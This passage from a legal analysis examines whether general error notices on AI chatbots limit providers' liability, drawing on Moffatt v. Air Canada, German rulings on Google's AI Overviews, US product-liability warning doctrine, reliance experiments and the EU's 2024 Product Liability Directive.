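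With a warning beside the chatbot, Air Canada would have had a better chance of arguing that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable. Tribunal member Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to treat one part of the website as less accurate than another. A warning beside the chatbot, with none on the policy page, would have given Moffatt one. The airline could also have pointed out that several hundred dollars depended on the chatbot's answer, and that Moffatt could have checked it with one click and spoke to an agent the same day.

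Moffatt could reply, as Nora could, that the notice did not single out the rule in question. Rivers' remark about double-checking also helps Moffatt, because a company that tells customers to check still has to explain why it is reasonable to leave the checking to them. The answer may depend mostly on the notice's wording. A decision-maker who shared Rivers' views would probably not have found "Answers may be wrong" sufficient, but might have divided the loss between the parties because of it. The airline would have had a much stronger case if the notice had said that the chatbot could not confirm fare rules and that only the "Bereavement travel" page was reliable.

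The airline could also have gone beyond a notice by adding an exclusion clause. In the scholars' email discussion, Kelvin Low wonders whether the tariff contained an entire-agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms, and whether a court would enforce it against a consumer. Under *Tercon Contractors v. British Columbia* (2010), a Canadian court asks whether the clause covers what happened, whether it was unconscionable when the parties made the contract, and whether some public policy outweighs enforcing it. A clause that doesn't mention statements made before the sale might fail at the first step, since Moffatt read the chatbot's answer before buying a ticket.

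British Columbia's Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act adds a narrower limit. It voids any waiver of the rights it gives consumers, except where the Act allows one. Those rights include a claim for loss caused by a deceptive practice, which covers a supplier's representation that is capable of misleading a consumer. The Act does not void every waiver of an ordinary negligence claim, so a well-drafted clause might have defeated the claim that Rivers decided while leaving Moffatt free to bring one under the Act. Air Canada might have answered that federal law governs airline tariffs.

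A warning that the chatbot may make errors is not a waiver, so the Act would not void it. But the warning could still affect whether the chatbot's answer was capable of misleading anyone, and the dispute would again be about how much information the customer had been given on the screen.

### German rulings on whether users should check

German courts have since considered whether a company can rely on users to check an AI's answer. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. When someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had apparently confused them with other businesses. The first source it listed did not mention the publishers.

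Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had composed a new answer with claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They noted that liability for this kind of order does not depend on fault (LG München I, 2026, official German text). The publishers also did not have to show that a reader had relied on the overview, so their position was closer to Walters' than to Moffatt's.

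Google also argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is not generally released from liability for a statement just because others can disprove it. They compared the overview to a magazine's front page, where a headline that makes sense by itself can create liability even if the article inside corrects it. Like Rivers, they would not make users do the checking, and added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

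The overview had no prominent error notice. It had a label showing that AI had produced it and an icon that opened a box with further explanations, but the judges found that it contained no indication that its content might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, likewise connects the ruling to the absence of a visible warning. Google could therefore argue that a clear notice would change the result. But the principle that a speaker remains liable for a statement that readers could disprove would be a serious obstacle to that argument, because it does not depend on the absence of a notice.

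The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance. Google said in June that it planned to appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search answers in a trademark case about imitation perfumes. It held that the search company did not control the content of the AI's text or present it as part of its own commercial communication (LG Berlin II, 2026). Trademark liability depends on whether a company used a brand in its own marketing, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

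A ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May is closer to *Moffatt*. A cosmetic-treatment company's chatbot had falsely told website visitors that its two well-known doctors were qualified specialists, and a consumer association sued under unfair-competition law. The company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the answers. The court rejected this argument. It found that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answers, and it doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. A visible notice would give a company more evidence of what its customers knew, but the court's doubt would still apply. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final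 in June.

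## Whether a general error notice meets a duty to warn

The Hamm court doubted that a company would install a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. American product liability law is more accepting of risky products, provided the seller adequately warns people of the risk. In a failure-to-warn claim, a court would have to decide whether a line such as "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" is an adequate warning. Even an adequate warning often doesn't end the provider's liability, because the claimant can still argue that the provider should have designed the chatbot differently.

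### What makes a warning adequate

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law approved in 1997 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. As Blitch and Schock (1998) point out, it does not establish the law of any jurisdiction. Florida, for example, has adopted a provision of the older Restatement (Second).

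Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Under the official commentary, courts should judge adequacy by considering the warning's content and clarity, its intensity, and the kind of people likely to use the product, but there is no set formula. According to FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels*, adequacy is usually a question for the fact finder, often a jury, and an inadequate warning is no better than none.

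*MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985) shows how specific a warning may have to be. Ortho warned women that its contraceptive pills could cause blood clots, which could be fatal and could form in the brain, but it did not use the word "stroke". Carole MacDonald had a stroke and testified that she would not have taken the pills if the warning had mentioned one. The highest court in Massachusetts reinstated the jury's verdict for her.

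In *Hood v. Ryobi America* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for a saw manufacturer whose warning did not list every possible consequence of ignoring it. Ryobi had told users not to operate the saw without the blade guards. Hood removed them, and the blade came off and injured him. He said he had thought the guards were there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade, and that Ryobi should have warned him that the blade could detach. The court held that the warning was adequate, partly because long lists can make warnings less effective.

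A chatbot provider would rely on *Hood*, but Ryobi gave its customers one specific instruction that would have prevented the injury. The warning "Check important info" is comparable only if users can tell which information is important and have a practical way to check it.

The looseness of section 2(c) has "bedeviled courts and commentators alike", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement (Third), now want to require claimants to propose a "reasonable alternative warning". This would protect providers from juries that infer a warning was bad just because someone was injured. But claimants could often meet the requirement. Even if a provider can't tell which medical answers are wrong, it can usually tell that an answer is about medication, and could display a more forceful warning beside it.

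### A lawyer, a patient and a person defamed

The 2023 ChatGPT notice was strongest on prominence, since OpenAI kept it directly below the text box. How adequate it was in other respects depends heavily on who was at risk.

A general error notice is probably adequate for a lawyer. Its wording doesn't obviously suggest that ChatGPT might invent a court decision and quotations from it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who cited several such decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), told the judge he had believed ChatGPT could not do this. But lawyers have a professional duty to read the cases they cite, and can look them up in minutes. Invented citations have also become notorious, and sellers generally have no duty to warn of risks their users already know.

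The lawyer's client is less able to protect himself, since he may never learn that anyone used a chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT instead of a lawyer also lacks the training to check its answers. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is suing over legal help that ChatGPT gave to Dela Torre. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that the complaint alleges she believed ChatGPT could act as her lawyer partly because OpenAI's marketing said it could pass the bar exam. Promotion of this kind can undo a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company's heavy promotion of an antibiotic had cancelled out its printed warnings.

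The notice is least convincing as a warning to a patient. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If this is true, "may produce inaccurate information" was a very mild description of the danger. Ortho's warning at least mentioned death and the brain. ChatGPT's notice would have been the same under a question about film trivia, so it did not become stronger as the risk increased.

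Patients need to know both how dangerous a medication error is and how likely this particular answer is to be wrong. OpenAI could reasonably argue that everyone already knows the danger, but the notice doesn't help patients judge the likelihood, and most can't check a tapering schedule without a doctor or pharmacist. The warning "Ask your neurologist before changing any dose" would be closer to Ryobi's instruction about the guards.

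However the warning is worded, a person defamed by a chatbot would normally have to sue for defamation, because product liability law does not ordinarily cover harm to reputation. Product liability can otherwise protect people who never used the product. A warning to a driver may well save a pedestrian, and a warning to a chatbot's user could similarly protect the person described if the user checked the accusation before repeating it.

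When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider may have warned only that business. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's Supreme Court asks whether relying on an intermediary to warn the final user was reasonable in the circumstances. A provider would have trouble passing that test if it knew its customer was building a medical chatbot and let the customer omit any warning.

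### Experiments on notices and reliance

Whether notices change behaviour bears on both adequacy and causation.

A small experiment found no statistically significant effect from the placement of a disclaimer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages on finance, medicine and AI. The passages had no disclaimer, a plain line at the end, a bold line at the end, or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 when there was none and 3.40 when it was bold, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

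This study is weak evidence for either side in a lawsuit. Participants who had seen no disclaimer still reported that it had moderately influenced them, so the question probably did not measure the disclaimer's influence. Todkar, a high-school student who presents the study as exploratory, asked participants about trust but did not observe whether they acted on it. Some participants said that an AI disclaimer increased their confidence by making the system seem honest. If a larger experiment confirmed this, claimants could argue that a general notice can increase reliance, but Todkar's evidence is a few written comments.

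Cautions about a particular answer have better support. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan fixed in advance, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. Overreliance on wrong answers fell but did not disappear. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

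*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later preregistered experiment with 308 people. Supporting explanations made people rely more on answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or inconsistent explanations. The finding about explanations is awkward for providers because a chatbot that adds fluent detail to every answer may increase reliance, while the notice below the answer is meant to reduce it.

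None of these experiments can establish what a particular claimant would have done. The two by Kim and colleagues are more useful to claimants, because they suggest that a cue close to the answer can change behaviour where a standing notice might not. Evidence that people ignore all warnings would help the provider. Under Florida law, for example, a claimant who did not read a product's warning label generally cannot prove causation.

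### Why an adequate warning may not end the case

Even if a jury finds the notice adequate, under the Restatement (Third) a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998) is the clearest example. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A prominent label warned against mixing these sizes, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. Martinez claimed that Goodrich should have used a safer design for the edge of the tire, as its competitors did, but he did not claim that the warning was inadequate. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the finding that the tire was defective.

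A claimant could not demand a chatbot that never makes errors, since nobody knows how to build one, but narrower changes are often possible. A provider might have its chatbot refuse to write a schedule for stopping seizure medication, or check every legal citation against a database before showing it. The provider could respond that these changes would block many useful answers. A court would then have to weigh the loss of those answers against the injuries the changes would prevent, and the warning would be only one factor.

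*Nippon Life* may test this distinction. OpenAI allegedly amended its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit users from obtaining tailored legal advice, and Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* asks whether the change is an admission or a defense. Stanford Law School's commentary calls such a prohibition a disclaimer, not a design safeguard. That seems right if the chatbot still gives the advice the terms forbid. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that ChatGPT would produce legal advice, including draft contracts, for anyone who asked.

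Exclusion clauses are also weaker when someone is physically hurt. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers, limits on remedies and similar contract terms do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to persons from a new product. In a court that followed this rule, OpenAI's $100 cap would not limit an otherwise valid claim by the epilepsy patient's parents. Section 18 does not prevent OpenAI from using the error notice as evidence of an adequate warning.

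Neither rule is much help to someone who, like Nora, has lost only money. Under section 21, product liability covers economic loss when it results from harm to a person or to property other than the product itself. An injured patient could recover lost wages, but Nippon Life would have difficulty recovering its legal costs this way. The notice and the exclusion clause therefore remain largely effective against claims for purely financial losses.

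### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

This analysis assumes that the chatbot is a product. If a court instead treats it as a service, section 18 does not apply and the exclusion clause may limit even an injury claim, depending on the state.

Providers have a strong precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that strict product liability does not cover the ideas and expression in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

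*Winter* also considered warnings very close to an error notice. The readers argued that Putnam should at least have warned them that the information was incomplete and not fully reliable, or that Putnam had not checked the text. The court required neither warning. Putnam could not have known what to warn about without investigating the contents, which it had no duty to do, and it did not need to disclaim a guarantee it had never given. A provider could argue from this that it had no duty to post an error notice.

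But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book; it bought finished copies from a British publisher. An AI company trains the model that composes the answer, and knows from its own testing that the model makes errors. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Chatbots resemble both the book and the software in some ways.

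*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a role-playing chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms.

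Hallucination claims fit this distinction badly because the harm usually comes from a false sentence, which looks like an idea or expression. A claimant would have to identify a defect in the system, such as its failure to look up drug doses before answering. The judge did say that harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a patient could adapt that reasoning.

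The failure-to-warn claim in *Garcia* survived too, but on a narrow point. The defendants objected that the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, had not alleged that she normally read software warnings. The judge held that it was enough at that stage to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The judge did not decide whether any warning was adequate, and the case settled before a ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

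The 2026 rulings have mostly been procedural. In February, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI over psychological harm, self-harm and suicide (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The suits include failure-to-warn claims, but the coordination order does not decide them. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, a judge ruled that a similar state case was not a reason to pause or dismiss the claims (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). That ruling did not address warnings either. In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that the changing outputs of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

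The First Amendment could make the product question much less important. The *Garcia* judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. If higher courts decide that the Constitution protects such output, most negligence and other tort claims would probably fail, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

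### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled part of this dispute by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

The new directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely economic loss. Nora and Moffatt would therefore have to rely on other law, as would someone who suffered only reputational harm.

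Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation, including labels and instructions, but under the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 prevents companies from excluding this liability by contract. A provider in Europe could use an error notice as evidence of what users were entitled to expect, but not as a complete defense to a claim of defective design.

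The directive may still leave open the status of a false answer, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A patient harmed by a chatbot would have to persuade a court that the defect was in the software that generated the advice, much as an American claimant would after *Garcia*.

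### The incentives that notices create

Clay Calvert argues in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) that *Walters* encourages AI companies to warn users repeatedly and work hard to reduce errors. He adds that it encourages journalists to verify chatbot output, because a newspaper that repeats a false accusation is more likely to lose a libel case than the company whose chatbot produced it.

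However, Judge Cason's ruling on meaning, which relied partly on the notices, was enough by itself to decide the case. Goldman observes that such suits would be moot if other courts accept notices as enough to defeat defamatory meaning. This undercuts Calvert's argument, because providers would then have no reason under defamation law to spend anything on accuracy, although they might have good commercial reasons.

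Goldman also sees a problem with the fault ground, because courts judge care partly by industry practice and OpenAI is so dominant that it "essentially sets its own industry standard". Companies without its resources might find that standard harder to meet.

It is therefore realistic to worry that providers could use warnings to avoid liability at little cost. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* describes warnings as "exceedingly inexpensive" to adopt, and notes that too many can desensitise or confuse users. A provider could add notices that protect it in court but make each notice less useful to readers. The danger is greatest for reputational and purely financial harm, where section 18 and the rule about safer designs give claimants little help. A patient with a physical injury has better protection if a court accepts that the chatbot is a product.

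Courts could reduce the danger by giving a notice weight only if there is evidence that it changes what users do. Providers are well placed to produce that evidence, since they could show different notices to different groups of users and measure how many open a source or look for a second opinion before acting on an answer.
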